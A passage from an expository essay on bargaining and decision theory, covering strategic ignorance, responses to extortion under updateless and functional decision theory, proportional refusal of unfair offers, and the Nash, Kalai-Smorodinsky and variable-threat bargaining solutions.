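- The recommended actions must remain worth following whoever has looked and whoever hasn't.

Under the last condition, the other players cannot deter someone from ignoring a message by threatening a punishment they wouldn't want to carry out. Taneva and Wiseman prove that a designer can achieve an outcome with some choice of messages if and only if the outcome meets these conditions. In the auction, publishing the full report does not meet them because the small company would rather ignore the report.

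A designer can sometimes remove a player's advantage from staying uninformed by telling the other player more. In another of their examples, a player gets a payoff of 1 by looking at its message and 1.5 by publicly ignoring it. But if the designer also reveals the facts to the second player, there is an equilibrium in which ignoring the message yields only 1. The second player doesn't use those facts when both players have looked at their messages, so they matter only because they make it credible that the second player would respond to the first's ignorance in a way that hurts the first.

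Ignorance can also be self-defeating when everyone can choose it. Taneva and Wiseman construct a game between two identical players who would do best if both knew the facts. But each player does better by ignoring the facts, whatever the other does, because the other responds so much more favourably to an uninformed player. Both stay ignorant and end up worse off, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma over attempts to commit.

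### Refusing to hear low offers

A bargainer may be able to block the offers it doesn't want to hear and still receive the others. *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2024) models a proposer who makes an offer in every period and a vetoer who accepts or rejects it. Neither knows how much the other values a deal. Before the first offer, the vetoer can announce a threshold and say that it will reject every offer below it unseen. In Hwang's illustration, a union announces a minimum wage of $10 an hour and hands the talks to a leader who discards any lower proposal unread. If the employer approaches the members directly, they refer the employer back to the leader.

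Suppose the employer can afford 4 with probability one-half and otherwise only 1, and that a union in the weakest possible position would accept anything above 0. If the union sets a threshold of 4, it gets 4 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2. If it sets a threshold of 1, it always gets 1. The higher threshold is better if the chance that the employer can afford 4 is more than one in four. Hwang shows that there is then an equilibrium in which the vetoer, here the union, sets the high threshold and never changes it, however weak or strong its position.

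Under this equilibrium the vetoer takes the whole gain from any deal, so it can use a precondition to exploit the other side as well as to protect itself. The equilibrium also prevents some deals. An employer who can afford only 1 never reaches an agreement, although a weak union would gain from one.

Reading offers and resolving to reject low ones works less well than staying uninformed. An employer who can't afford the union's demand could repeat a lower offer until the union believed it couldn't pay more, and a weak union would then want to accept. Hwang finds that, under fairly general conditions, a vetoer that sees every offer cannot keep its minimum independent of how badly it needs a deal.

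The threshold must also be hard to change. Hwang assumes that a vetoer can abandon its threshold but cannot lower it. His reason is that a union that moved from $10 to $9 would reveal that it was listening after all. In his equilibrium, a vetoer that abandoned its threshold would get only the lowest offer that the weakest vetoer would accept, so it has no reason to abandon it. If a union could lower its threshold slightly without losing credibility, the precondition would be much weaker.

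### Doubt, missed warnings and threats that get through

A player who claims to be uninformed must convince its rival. Suppose A expects B to ask for 5 if B hasn't seen A's demand, but suspects that B may have secretly looked. If A asks for 5, it gets 5 either way. If it asks for 9, it gets 9 if B has looked and nothing if B hasn't. Asking for 9 is better for A only if it thinks the chance that B has looked is above 5/9, or about 56%. A can therefore have good reason to accept an even split even when it is quite suspicious, but B would still do well to show A that it cannot look.

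Being unreachable is riskier for the warehouse owner if the extortionist doesn't know about it. He may hire his accomplice anyway, and she would then lose the building, for a payoff of -10, with no chance to pay him and get -6 instead. If every extortionist threatens a reachable owner, being unreachable is better for her only if fewer than six in ten would still hire an accomplice when they can't reach her.

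She also misses useful letters, such as a warning that the wiring is unsafe or a good offer for the building. She could have an assistant open her post and pass on only the useful letters, but the assistant would have to withhold even a frightening and credible threat. If the extortionist expects the assistant to give in and tell her, he has a reason to write.

The owner must also block every channel before the threat arrives, because the extortionist needs only one that works. He could shout the threat through her window. Once she has heard it and believes that the accomplice is bound to act, she cannot unlearn this, and her best response is to pay.

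## The case for disregarding what one has already seen

The warehouse owner can still refuse to pay after she hears the threat. Paying is her best option only if she takes the threat as given when she compares her options. She could instead follow the policy that looked best before anyone threatened her, which decision theorists call updateless choice.

### Scoring policies by the prior

An updateless agent goes through five steps.

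1. It takes its prior, meaning the beliefs it held before the observations in question.
2. It lists the policies open to it.
3. It works out each policy's expected payoff under the prior, including how others would respond to an agent with that policy.
4. It adopts the policy with the highest score.
5. When an observation comes, it does what the policy prescribes, without scoring the options again.

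Most of the dispute is about the fifth step. The standard illustration comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Suppose a predictor that everyone rightly trusts tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks a player for $100 and gives her nothing back. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $1,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. (Nesov's own prize was $10,000, and his coin worked the other way round.)

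| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay if asked | -$100 | $1,000 | $450 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying is better by $450 in expectation. After heads, the player can no longer win the $1,000 and paying only costs her $100, so a player who makes best replies refuses, while an updateless player still pays.

A player who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused to pay, much as Schelling's house buyer used a bet to commit himself. Nesov ruled this out by having the predictor appear only after the coin toss, so only the player's own way of reasoning can make her pay.

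At these stakes, paying is the better policy if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time.

A player who has seen heads may not care about a $450 average, since she will never collect any of it. A symmetrical version of the game is harder to dismiss. The predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives $1,000 to anyone who would have paid had it landed the other way. Players who pay whichever way it lands always end up with $900, while those who always refuse end up with nothing, even though refusing saves them $100 whichever side they see.

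The best policy depends on the player's prior. Suppose she might instead have met a reverse predictor, which gives $1,000 to people who would refuse the ordinary one. If she put the chance of meeting the reverse predictor above about 31%, refusing was the better policy.

In the threat game, if the extortionist reads the owner's policy correctly, a policy of refusing threats gives her 0, because he leaves her alone, and a policy of conceding gives her -6. An updateless owner adopts the first policy and would keep to it even after receiving a threat.

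If he sometimes misreads her, refusing is better only if refusers receive fewer than six threats for every ten that conceders receive, as with being unreachable. An updateless owner who thinks extortionists can't tell refusers from conceders will plan to concede and then do so. So updateless choice leads to refusal only for an owner who believes that her policy affects who threatens her.

### Gauthier and McClennen

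Philosophers defended similar ideas before anyone used the word "updateless". In the 1980s David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt an intention, it is rational to act on it. He applied this to nuclear deterrence and argued that a state that rationally formed the intention to retaliate would be rational to retaliate if deterrence failed.

Gauthier later changed his mind about threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that an agent should stick to a plan only while it can expect to do better by continuing than if it had never adopted the plan. An owner whose known refusal keeps extortionists away passes this test. But if an extortionist threatens her anyway, she can expect -10 if she sticks to her plan, and she would have had -6 if she had never adopted it. Gauthier's later view therefore gives her no reason to keep refusing once her refusal has failed to deter a threat.

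Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defended "resolute choice", in which an agent adopts a plan and carries it out even at points where, judged on its own, another action would look better. Philosophers contrast this with naive choice, which ignores the problem, and with sophisticated choice, which is the backward induction used earlier for the threat game. Applied to the owner, the three look like this:

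| Type of chooser | What she plans | What she would do if threatened | Her payoff if the extortionist reads her correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | Refuse | Pay | -6 |
| Sophisticated | Pay, because she foresees that she would | Pay | -6 |
| Resolute | Refuse | Refuse | 0 |

Interpreters disagree about what resoluteness is. On one reading, a resolute agent can commit itself internally, without a contract or a time lock. On another, it makes no commitment but treats its earlier plan as part of its current situation when choosing. On the first reading, resolute choice is a way of binding oneself in advance, with the drawback that nobody else can see the commitment.

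### Functional decision theory on blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, tried to derive the refusal of threats from a general rule of choice. They compared their rule with the two main existing ones, causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best effects, and evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. Under functional decision theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure and asks what the world would be like if that procedure had a different output. An accurate predictor's forecast depends on the same output, so the agent reasons as if the forecast would change along with its action.

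Their blackmail case closely resembles the warehouse case, with software in place of the accomplice. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her target $1,000,000 each if it became public. She can start a program that will publish it unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts the target perfectly and starts the program only if she expects payment.

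Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory pay, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this, so she starts the program. Both kinds of agent would pay beforehand to bind themselves to refuse.

An agent that follows functional decision theory refuses to pay, because it compares two other possibilities. If its procedure responds to the blackmail letter by paying, the blackmailer will have foreseen this and sent the letter, and the agent loses $1,000. If its procedure responds by refusing, she will have foreseen that too and sent no letter.

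Suppose now that the blackmailer sometimes expects payment from an agent that would refuse. If she makes this mistake 0.09% of the time, a refuser loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000. The agent still refuses, even while holding a letter that it knows she sent by mistake. The break-even error rate is 0.1%, above which the agent pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which it would pay, which looks like a slip for 0.11%.)

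This leaves very little room for error because the harm is a thousand times the payment. In the warehouse, where the harm is less than twice the payment, the corresponding threshold is 60%. A more harmful threat makes a policy of refusing riskier for the target, but it doesn't change the refusal rate that would deter a threatener.

The calculation also needs a model of how the blackmailer's choice depends on the target's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares assume one, and say that working out such dependencies from observation may be the largest open problem for their theory. The dependence is obvious when the blackmailer is a perfect predictor. But an ordinary extortionist might rely on the target's reputation and the state of her locks, and it is much less clear that he would have acted differently if her reasoning had led her to another conclusion.

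In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of the theory in which the agent chooses a whole policy, as in the five steps above. They think this makes a difference only in some problems with several agents, and bargaining problems have several agents.

### The case for paying

Opponents reason from the moment the threat arrives. The accomplice has his instructions, refusing gives the owner -10, and paying gives her -6. The extortionist might well have stayed away if he had expected her to refuse, but he has already threatened her, and nothing she does now can change that.

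Opponents can agree that refusers do better on the whole. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who criticised functional decision theory on his blog, says decision theorists commonly accept that being irrational can sometimes be better. In one of his examples, Stormy knows about an indiscretion of Donald's and is considering blackmail. If she knew that he would expose her whatever the consequences for him, she would leave him alone, so he would benefit from being that sort of person. On the standard view, it doesn't follow that exposing her is rational once she has blackmailed him. Similarly, if a demon tortured everyone who reasoned well, people who reasoned badly would be better off, but they would still be reasoning badly.

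Yudkowsky and Soares would object to the comparison with the demon, because the demon punishes people for how they reason, whereas the blackmailer responds only to what they would do. They call a problem "fair" if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, and they say they have found no intuitively fair problem in which their theory loses to a rival. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Even with a precise definition, they would be showing which kind of agent does best across a whole problem, while their opponents are asking what an agent should do partway through it, after things have already gone wrong.

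Another argument for updateless choice is that other agents work against themselves, because they want to commit to refusing before the threat but pay after it. This is a fair criticism of the naive owner, but the sophisticated owner never abandons a plan, because she foresees that she would pay and plans accordingly. It isn't inconsistent for her to want a device that would bind her to refuse. She buys one if it is offered, and otherwise accepts that she will get -6.

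Defenders of updateless choice can propose a stricter test, which an agent passes only if it would keep its way of choosing even when it could rewrite it. The sophisticated owner would fail, because before any threat she would turn herself into someone who refuses. But opponents don't accept that failing this test is a defect. The sophisticated owner would also take a pill that made her violently unreasonable if extortionists would hear about it, and few people would conclude that it is rational to be violently unreasonable.

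Another difficulty is that the owner may never have considered extortion before the threat arrived. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) asks what could persuade someone who doesn't already follow updateless decision theory (UDT) to act as if they did. One answer is a general commitment, made in advance, to act from then on as one would have wanted to commit to acting. Even a causal decision theorist can approve of this commitment, because the agent makes it for ordinary reasons. But an owner who first thinks about extortion when threatened has made no such commitment.

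Even if she has made such a resolution, its timing can matter. Suppose the extortionist assessed her in March and she made her resolution in April. Her resolution can't have affected his assessment, so if she made it for causal reasons, it doesn't commit her to refusing him. If she made it for evidential reasons, it may still commit her to refusing, because her resolving in April is evidence of what he saw in March.

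*Disentangling four motivations* also considers reasons that would apply to an unprepared owner. If the extortionist predicts people by simulating them in detail, the owner can't be sure she isn't a simulation whose refusal would protect the real owner. But detailed simulations take a lot of computation, and a crude copy of her might choose differently. She might also care about what happens in possible worlds other than the one she observes, including those where the extortionist never contacts an owner who would refuse. If she doesn't care about those worlds, this gives her no reason to refuse.

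### Learning without responding

An updateless owner can read all her post because her policy is never to pay an extortionist, whatever the threat. The policy can prescribe different actions for other letters, so when one warns her about the wiring, she has it repaired. The unreachable owner missed that warning because she protected herself from threats by opening none of her post.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Martín Soto, a researcher who had worked on formal models of updateless choice, discussed this distinction online in 2024. Soto had described updateless agents as scared to learn more, in case others exploited what they knew. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognise updatelessness in this description. He argued that an updateless agent reacts to what it learns as its past self would have wanted, so it should never need to stay ignorant. He allowed one exception, a rival that punished the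 agent specifically for having learned something, and he thought the rival would lose by doing so.

Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn and said he had been simplifying for lay readers, but his main argument didn't depend on the simplification. An updateless agent still has to decide, from its prior, which of its actions may depend on which information. Letting its actions depend on more information helps it respond better in some situations but lets other agents exploit it in others. Soto saw no way to balance the two without relying on the agent's own beliefs, and agents with different beliefs may choose incompatible policies.

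Yudkowsky's claim also seems to require that others can tell the agent is updateless. In Poulsen and Roos's experiment, A players asked for more than half on average when they saw that B would look. Suppose a B player had resolved to ask for half whatever she saw. She had no way to tell A this, so A would often have asked for more than half and both would have got nothing. She would have done better by visibly refusing to look.

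### A regress

Soto argued that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which information to use, because the rule for choosing which information to use either depends on that information or doesn't. If it does, others can exploit the rule just as they would have exploited the action. If it doesn't, the agent is choosing from its prior, which is what an updateless agent does anyway.

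Suppose the owner resolves to read each threat and ignore it if that seems wise. An extortionist who knows this can send photographs of the accomplice and the petrol to persuade her that his threat is an exception. She could instead resolve to ignore all threats, even those with photographs. But she would then be relying on what she believed about extortionists when she made the resolution, and those beliefs may have been wrong.

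An updateless agent can choose to respond to evidence just as an ordinary agent would, if its prior favours that policy, so by the standard of its prior it can't do worse than an ordinary agent. But the prior may be poor. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, considers a repeated mugging that rests on a single coin toss. At the stakes used above, agreeing to each request for $100 had an expected value of $450 before the toss, so a player who has paid ten times and lost $1,000 has the same reason to pay again. If her prior left out the possibility that the predictor is a fraud, no number of losses would make her stop.

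The trade-off would disappear if an agent could foresee every situation it might face, since it could decide in advance where to use each piece of information and where to ignore it. Soto worries about agents that have to make these decisions while they still know very little.

### Updating on thought alone

One proposal is for an agent to take account of whatever it works out by calculation but stay updateless about what it observes. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it could still refuse to pay after reading a threat.

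An agent following this proposal would lose money in muggings where the "coin" is mathematical. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is even, and would have given $1,000 to a willing payer if it were odd. Before calculating the digit, the agent would have wanted to commit to paying, but once it has calculated that the digit is even, it keeps the $100. One supporter of the proposal accepted this loss because such cases seem rare. *Disentangling four motivations* gives another reason to accept it. A coin that landed heads could have landed tails, but there is no possible world in which an even digit of pi is odd, and the essay calls it nonsensical to care about what happens in impossible worlds.

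Soto doubted that the line between calculation and observation is sharp, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. He was more concerned that other agents might not respect that line and might exploit what an agent learns by thinking. In the warehouse example, the owner may know the extortionist well enough to deduce, without any letter, that he has already hired his accomplice. Under this proposal, she would treat that as settled and pay. The extortionist would then have a reason to make his commitments easy to deduce.

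### Open-minded updatelessness

Another proposal, from Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), is to keep the updateless rule but let agents correct a prior that left out a relevant possibility they hadn't thought of. It responds to a concern that future AI systems might hurry into commitments before thinking of everything that matters.

One example is a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first and a player called Alice sees its move. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she drives on, -1 if it drives on and she swerves, and -10 if they crash. The predictor drives on only if it predicts that Alice would swerve in response. If this is the only kind of predictor Alice has thought of, her best policy is to drive on whatever the predictor does, since it will then swerve.

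Now suppose the predictor drives on anyway. Alice then considers for the first time that some predictors might drive on whatever her policy is. Macé and colleagues call these predictors "crazy".

A closed-minded Alice sticks to her original policy and crashes. An open-minded Alice asks what prior she should have started with if she had thought of crazy predictors, and she follows the policy it favours. If that prior gives crazy predictors probability *p*, always driving on has an expected payoff of -10*p*. Swerving when the predictor drives on gives her -1 against either kind of predictor, so she swerves if *p* is above 1/10.

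A new idea changes the open-minded Alice's prior, but she still doesn't use the predictor's move as evidence about which kind she is facing. An ordinary reasoner who had planned to drive on would conclude that the predictor must be crazy, because a normal one would have swerved. She would then get out of its way. But if Alice thinks she should have put *p* at 5%, she drives on and crashes, because under that prior driving on had an expected payoff of -0.5 and swerving had one of -1.

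A normal predictor could try to exploit an open-minded Alice by driving on to make her think of crazy predictors. If her revised prior puts *p* above 1/10, she swerves and gets -1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, an agent cannot both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be immune to this kind of exploitation. They describe a version in which Alice keeps her old policy whenever changing it would let someone exploit her. They prefer the exploitable version, because the alternative can commit her to crashing into crazy predictors even when swerving is the better policy by her revised prior.

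An extortionist could try the same trick on the warehouse owner by telling her about arsonists who threaten everyone and burn the buildings of all who refuse. An open-minded owner who had never thought of such arsonists would reconsider her policy. But if other extortionists correctly predict whether she would pay, she would start paying only if she decided that she should have expected more than 60% of extortionists to be of this kind.

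Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should set its prior after thinking of something new, and when an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded. One possible reason to become closed-minded is that rivals may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. An agent that expects this has a reason to fix its policy early, before it has thought of everything that might change its mind.

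## Refusing in proportion, and deciding what is fair

If the warehouse owner refuses every threat, she gets -10 each time an extortionist misjudges her and threatens her anyway. But extortionists in the threat game break even when she refuses two-thirds of the time, so she can deter those who know her policy and still pay slightly less than one time in three.

If she pays 30% of the time, at random, an extortionist can expect 4 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.7, or -0.2, from threatening her, and does better to leave her alone. If an extortionist threatens her anyway, she can expect -8.8 instead of -10.

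Refusing in proportion, rather than always, helps a player much more in Chicken. Suppose a player thinks both drivers should yield, which gives each of them 4, but the other driver has committed to aggression. The aggressor gets 6 if the player yields and -10 if they crash, so it averages less than 4 if the player yields less than seven-eighths of the time. If the player yields 85% of the time, the aggressor averages 3.6 and the player averages 0.2, compared with -10 for never yielding. The player can yield this often because, compared with the fair outcome, the aggressor gains only 2 by winning and loses 14 in a crash.

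### Unequal offers

Eliezer Yudkowsky has applied the same reasoning to dividing a sum of money. Suppose one player proposes a division of 10, and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The responder thinks a fair share is 5, but the proposer demands 6. If the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the proposer gets just under 5 on average, so it would have done better to demand 5. For any demand *x* above 5, the corresponding limit is 5/*x*:

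| Proposer demands | Responder is left with | Responder accepts just under | Responder expects about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 4 | 83% | 3.33 |
| 7 | 3 | 71% | 2.14 |
| 8 | 2 | 63% | 1.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 56% | 0.56 |

A responder who rejected every unequal offer would give proposers the same reason to be fair, but would get nothing from proposers who still made unequal offers. Another simple rule is to accept with a probability equal to the share offered, such as 40% for an offer of 4 out of 10. Under this rule, the proposer's best demand is also 5, but the responder rejects even fair offers half the time.

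The acceptance rate has to be slightly below 5/*x*, and further below it for larger demands. If it were exactly 5/*x*, the proposer would get 5 on average whatever it demanded, so it would have no reason to choose the fair division.

The rule is most useful when the proposer is sincere. If the proposer believes that its fair share is 5.5, the deal fails about 9% of the time and the responder gets about 4.1 on average. If both players insisted on their own idea of fairness, they would always get nothing. The players lose more under the rule when they disagree more, so two players who nearly agree lose little.

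*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presented an earlier version of the idea that didn't use randomness. Yudkowsky suggested accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. In his example, two players get 8 each if they fail to cooperate. The first thinks 12 each is fair, and the second thinks 11 for the first and 13 for itself is fair. The first player should refuse (11, 13), because accepting it would reward the second for having a self-serving idea of fairness. But it can accept (10, 11), because the second would have got 12 by agreeing to the even split. The second player can also accept (10, 11), because the first gets less than the 11 that the second considers fair.

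A few responders who accept anything can make unfair demands profitable. Suppose 10% of responders do this and proposers can't tell who they are. If the other 90% accept a demand for 9 just under 5/9 of the time, a proposer who asks for 9 gets about 5.4 on average, which is better than asking for 5. To make the demand unprofitable, the 90% must accept it less than about 51% of the time. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the discussion of his essay, arguing that the penalty for unfairness has to be steep enough to outweigh the gains from exploiting a few weak bargainers.

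### What the rule requires

The target needs some way to commit to its policy, as it would with a flat refusal, because a responder choosing between 4 and nothing does best to accept, regardless of the dice roll.

The other side must also know the rate, which is harder to demonstrate than a flat refusal. If the warehouse owner pays one extortionist, the others can't tell whether she pays 30% of the time or always. And no rate will deter an extortionist who has committed himself before learning it.

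A refusal has to be final too. Suppose a proposer demands 9, the responder accepts with probability 5/9, and after a rejection the proposer can still offer an even split. The proposer then gets about 7.2 on average and the responder about 2.8. The responder could avoid this by rejecting every offer before the last and randomizing only on that one. But it may not know which offer is the last, and sometimes it makes sense to reopen a negotiation. For example, a buyer may come back with a better offer after its other options turn out worse than it expected, and a seller who had sworn never to reconsider would lose that sale.

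The target also needs to know roughly what the threatener would gain and lose. If a concession were worth 8 to the extortionist instead of 4, he would gain 1 on average from threatening an owner who paid 30% of the time. An owner who knows nothing about the extortionist's payoffs can't work out a safe rate of payment, so she can be sure of not rewarding threats only if she never pays.

### Recognising a threat

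All of this assumes the target can tell a threat from an ordinary demand. A lender who tells a borrower to pay the mortgage or lose the house sounds much like the extortionist. But suppose the lender would get 70 after costs from repossessing the house, and nothing from letting the borrower stay without paying. The lender would then repossess even if doing so couldn't influence the borrower, so its demand is a warning rather than a threat. A borrower who treated it as a threat and refused to pay two-thirds of the time would lose the house two-thirds of the time. A lender who knew about this policy in advance would probably have refused the loan.

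The lender's case is less clear if repossession costs more than the house is worth. Counting only this house, repossession would leave the lender worse off than saying nothing, which makes the demand a threat. But the lender may gain overall because its other borrowers see the repossession and keep paying. Whether the demand counts as a threat depends on whether we include the effect on those borrowers.

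A harm counts as a threat only relative to a baseline, meaning what would otherwise have happened. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, an online essay, defines blackmail as a choice between two options that are both worse for the target than the default, one of which benefits the blackmailer. If the default is worse for the target than both options, the same choice is ordinary trade. By the time the target is choosing, the default is no longer available, and the target can't infer it from the payoffs of the remaining options. Without some way of specifying the default, agreeing not to blow up someone's car could count as offering them a benefit.

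People often disagree about the default. A commenter on the essay imagined a bystander who will pull a drowning child from a pond only for $1,000. This is an offer of a service if the default is that the bystander walks past, but extortion if the default is that a decent person saves the child. When firefighters strike, the union and the city may each accuse the other of endangering the public, because each takes a different settlement as normal. In Chicken, a player who thinks the other driver has the right of way sees no threat in that driver's refusal to swerve, and always yields.

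Commenters proposed several tests for finding the baseline. One was to ask what the other party would have done if it had thought the target couldn't respond to incentives. By this test, the extortionist would have left the warehouse alone and the lender would still have repossessed the house. Another commenter objected that an agent that can't respond to incentives isn't well defined. The test also gives an extortionist a reason to make himself enjoy arson, so that his threats pass as warnings. The target could reply that he wouldn't have changed himself unless he had expected her to pay, but she would have to know where his preferences came from.

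Another test is to consider what the target's response would encourage. Paying an extortionist encourages people to look for buildings to burn, whereas paying a baker encourages people to bake. This test seems more suitable, because the reason for refusing is to deter threats. But the target still has to predict how others will react to its policy, which is also the hard part of applying functional decision theory to blackmail.

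A target may also not see clearly what the other side has claimed. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a player who claims resources and a responder who sees only an imperfect signal of the claim before accepting or contesting it. In the model, some conflict occurs even though both know each other's preferences, and there is more of it when the signal is less clear. If the game is repeated, the responder can deter aggressive claims when the claimant also sees the signal, but deterrence may be impossible when only the responder sees it.

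### Two standards of fairness

Two bargainers who agree on the baseline can still disagree about how to divide the gains. An even split of 10 is an obvious answer when only money matters and both sides value it equally. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) surveys the general rules that game theorists have proposed for other cases. A bargaining rule takes the set of payoffs the players could reach and the disagreement point, and returns one outcome.

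John Nash proved in 1950 that his solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains, is the only rule with four properties:

- It never picks an outcome if another would make someone better off and nobody worse off.
- It treats the players alike if their positions are symmetric.
- It doesn't depend on the units in which each player's payoff is measured.
- If some options disappear but the chosen outcome remains possible, it still picks that outcome.

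Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky (1975) objected to the last property. Their solution starts from the most each player could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. It then gives both players the same fraction of their largest possible gains, with that fraction as large as possible. They kept the first three properties but replaced the last with a requirement that new options never hurt a player if they leave the other player's best possible payoff unchanged.

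Suppose the possible outcomes, with player 1's payoff first, fill the area with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 6), and the players get (0, 0) if they disagree. Player 2 can get its maximum of 6 as long as player 1 gets no more than 6. Beyond that point, each extra unit for player 1 reduces the most player 2 can get by 1.5 units, so player 2 gets at most 15 − 1.5*x* if player 1 gets *x*.

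On the sloping edge, the product of the gains is *x*(15 − 1.5*x*), which falls as *x* rises above 6. On the flat edge, it is 6*x*, which rises until *x* reaches 6. The Nash solution is therefore (6, 6), with a product of 36.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Those gains are 10 and 6, so player 2's payoff must be 0.6 times player 1's payoff, *x*. Setting 0.6*x* equal to 15 − 1.5*x* gives *x* = 15/2.1. The solution is therefore about (7.14, 4.29), which is 71% of each player's largest possible gain.

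Both players can defend their preferred answer. Player 2 can imagine a larger set of options in which the players share 12 in any way they like. By symmetry, they should split it 6 and 6. The actual options are a subset of these and still include (6, 6), so Player 2 can argue that removing options nobody would have chosen should not change the agreement.

Player 1 can argue from a smaller set of options with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (7.14, 4.29) and (0, 6), where both rules pick (7.14, 4.29). Adding the remaining options changes neither player's best possible payoff, but it moves the Nash solution to (6, 6), which lowers player 1's payoff by 1.14. Player 1 can also object that (6, 6) gives player 2 its best possible payoff but gives player 1 only 60% of its own.

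If player 1 insists on at least 7.14 and player 2 insists on at least 6, no outcome satisfies both, so they end up at (0, 0) even though neither is bluffing or trying to exploit the other.

Proportionate refusal recovers much of the loss. If player 1 proposes (7.14, 4.29), player 2 thinks player 1 deserves only 6 and accepts with a probability just under 6/7.14, or 84%, so their expected payoffs are about (6, 3.6). If player 2 proposes (6, 6), player 1 thinks player 2 deserves only 4.29 and accepts with a probability just under 71%, so their expected payoffs are about (4.29, 4.29).

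A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposed giving each player what the other thinks it deserves. Here that gives (6, 4.29), which is at least as good for both players as either of those results. But player 1's payoff would then depend only on player 2's standard, so player 1 could adopt a harsher view of what player 2 deserves without losing anything, and use this as a threat. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by making each player lose something when it becomes greedier. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later essay, generalises his idea to more players by giving each a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

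The players might instead bargain over the rule itself. Kıbrıs describes a game by Eric van Damme (1986) in which each player announces a rule. If the rules conflict, the players discard every outcome that gives either player more than that player asked for, and apply both rules again to what is left. In the example, player 1 uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and asks for 7.14 in the first round, 6.41 in the second and 6.16 in the third, with later requests approaching 6. Player 2's rule leads it to ask for 6 every time. Player 1 therefore gains nothing by announcing the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Van Damme showed that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both players to announce Nash's. But the players would first have to agree to use this procedure, and player 1 could object that it favours player 2. Some theorists look instead for improvements that need no shared standard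 of fairness.

### Threats that move the settlement

Both solutions measure gains from the disagreement point, so a player may get a better deal by making disagreement worse for the other. In the example, suppose player 1 can ensure that player 2 gets -5 if they fail to agree. The Nash solution then moves from (6, 6) to about (6.67, 5), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (7.69, 3.46).

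Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, added threats of this kind to bargaining theory. In his variable-threat solution, each player first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree. The payoffs from carrying out both threats become the disagreement point, and the players settle at the Nash solution for that point. Each player therefore chooses its threat for its effect on the settlement. If the players agree, neither carries out its threat, but the threats still determine what each player receives.

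When payoffs are in money and the players can pay each other, they choose the joint action with the largest total payoff and split the gain over the disagreement point equally. Each player therefore gets half the total, plus half the difference between its own threat payoff and the other's. If a player lowers the other's threat payoff by 2, it gains 1, as long as its own threat payoff stays the same.

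Suppose a factory owner can run a noisy machine that earns him 4 and leaves his neighbour with nothing, or a quiet one that earns him 3 and lets her earn 6. She can influence him only by paying him. The quiet machine gives the largest total, 9. If he threatens to run the noisy machine, the disagreement point is (4, 0), and splitting the remaining 5 equally gives him 6.5 and her 2.5.

Now suppose he could also dump waste on her land, which would earn him nothing and cost her 20. Dumping is worse for him than running either machine, so he would never do it for its own sake. But threatening to dump moves the disagreement point to (0, -20) and the settlement to 14.5 for him and -5.5 for her. She pays him 11.5 to run the quiet machine.

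This gives everyone a reason to invent worse threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a pseudonymous online essay by Diffractor, gives the example of an option that its owner doesn't care about but the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. Having that option is worth $500 to its owner. If both players acquire equally harmful options, neither gains, but a player would lose by being the only one without such an option.

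The variable-threat solution also depends on players being bound by their threats. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) give it what they see as a firmer foundation by formalising Nash's suggestion for choosing among the equilibria of his two-stage game. They then apply similar reasoning to an indefinitely repeated game in which players can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there. The solution may therefore be a good prediction of how people with binding threats would bargain, but a target that wants to discourage threats still has reason not to adopt it as a standard of fairness.

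Diffractor considered an alternative in which the disagreement point has to be an equilibrium, so that each player's fallback is its best reply to the other's. The factory owner could then threaten to run the noisy machine but not to dump waste. One drawback is that many games have several equilibria, and players may want different ones as the fallback. In Chicken, each player would want the one in which the other yields. A commenter added that players would have a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining. If the owner came to enjoy dumping waste more than running the noisy machine, dumping would become his best reply.

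### The ROSE value

The ROSE value, which Diffractor proposed in 2022, takes a different approach to making threats less rewarding. The name is short for "random-order surplus extraction". For two players who can pay each other, it works like this:

1. One player leads and chooses an action.
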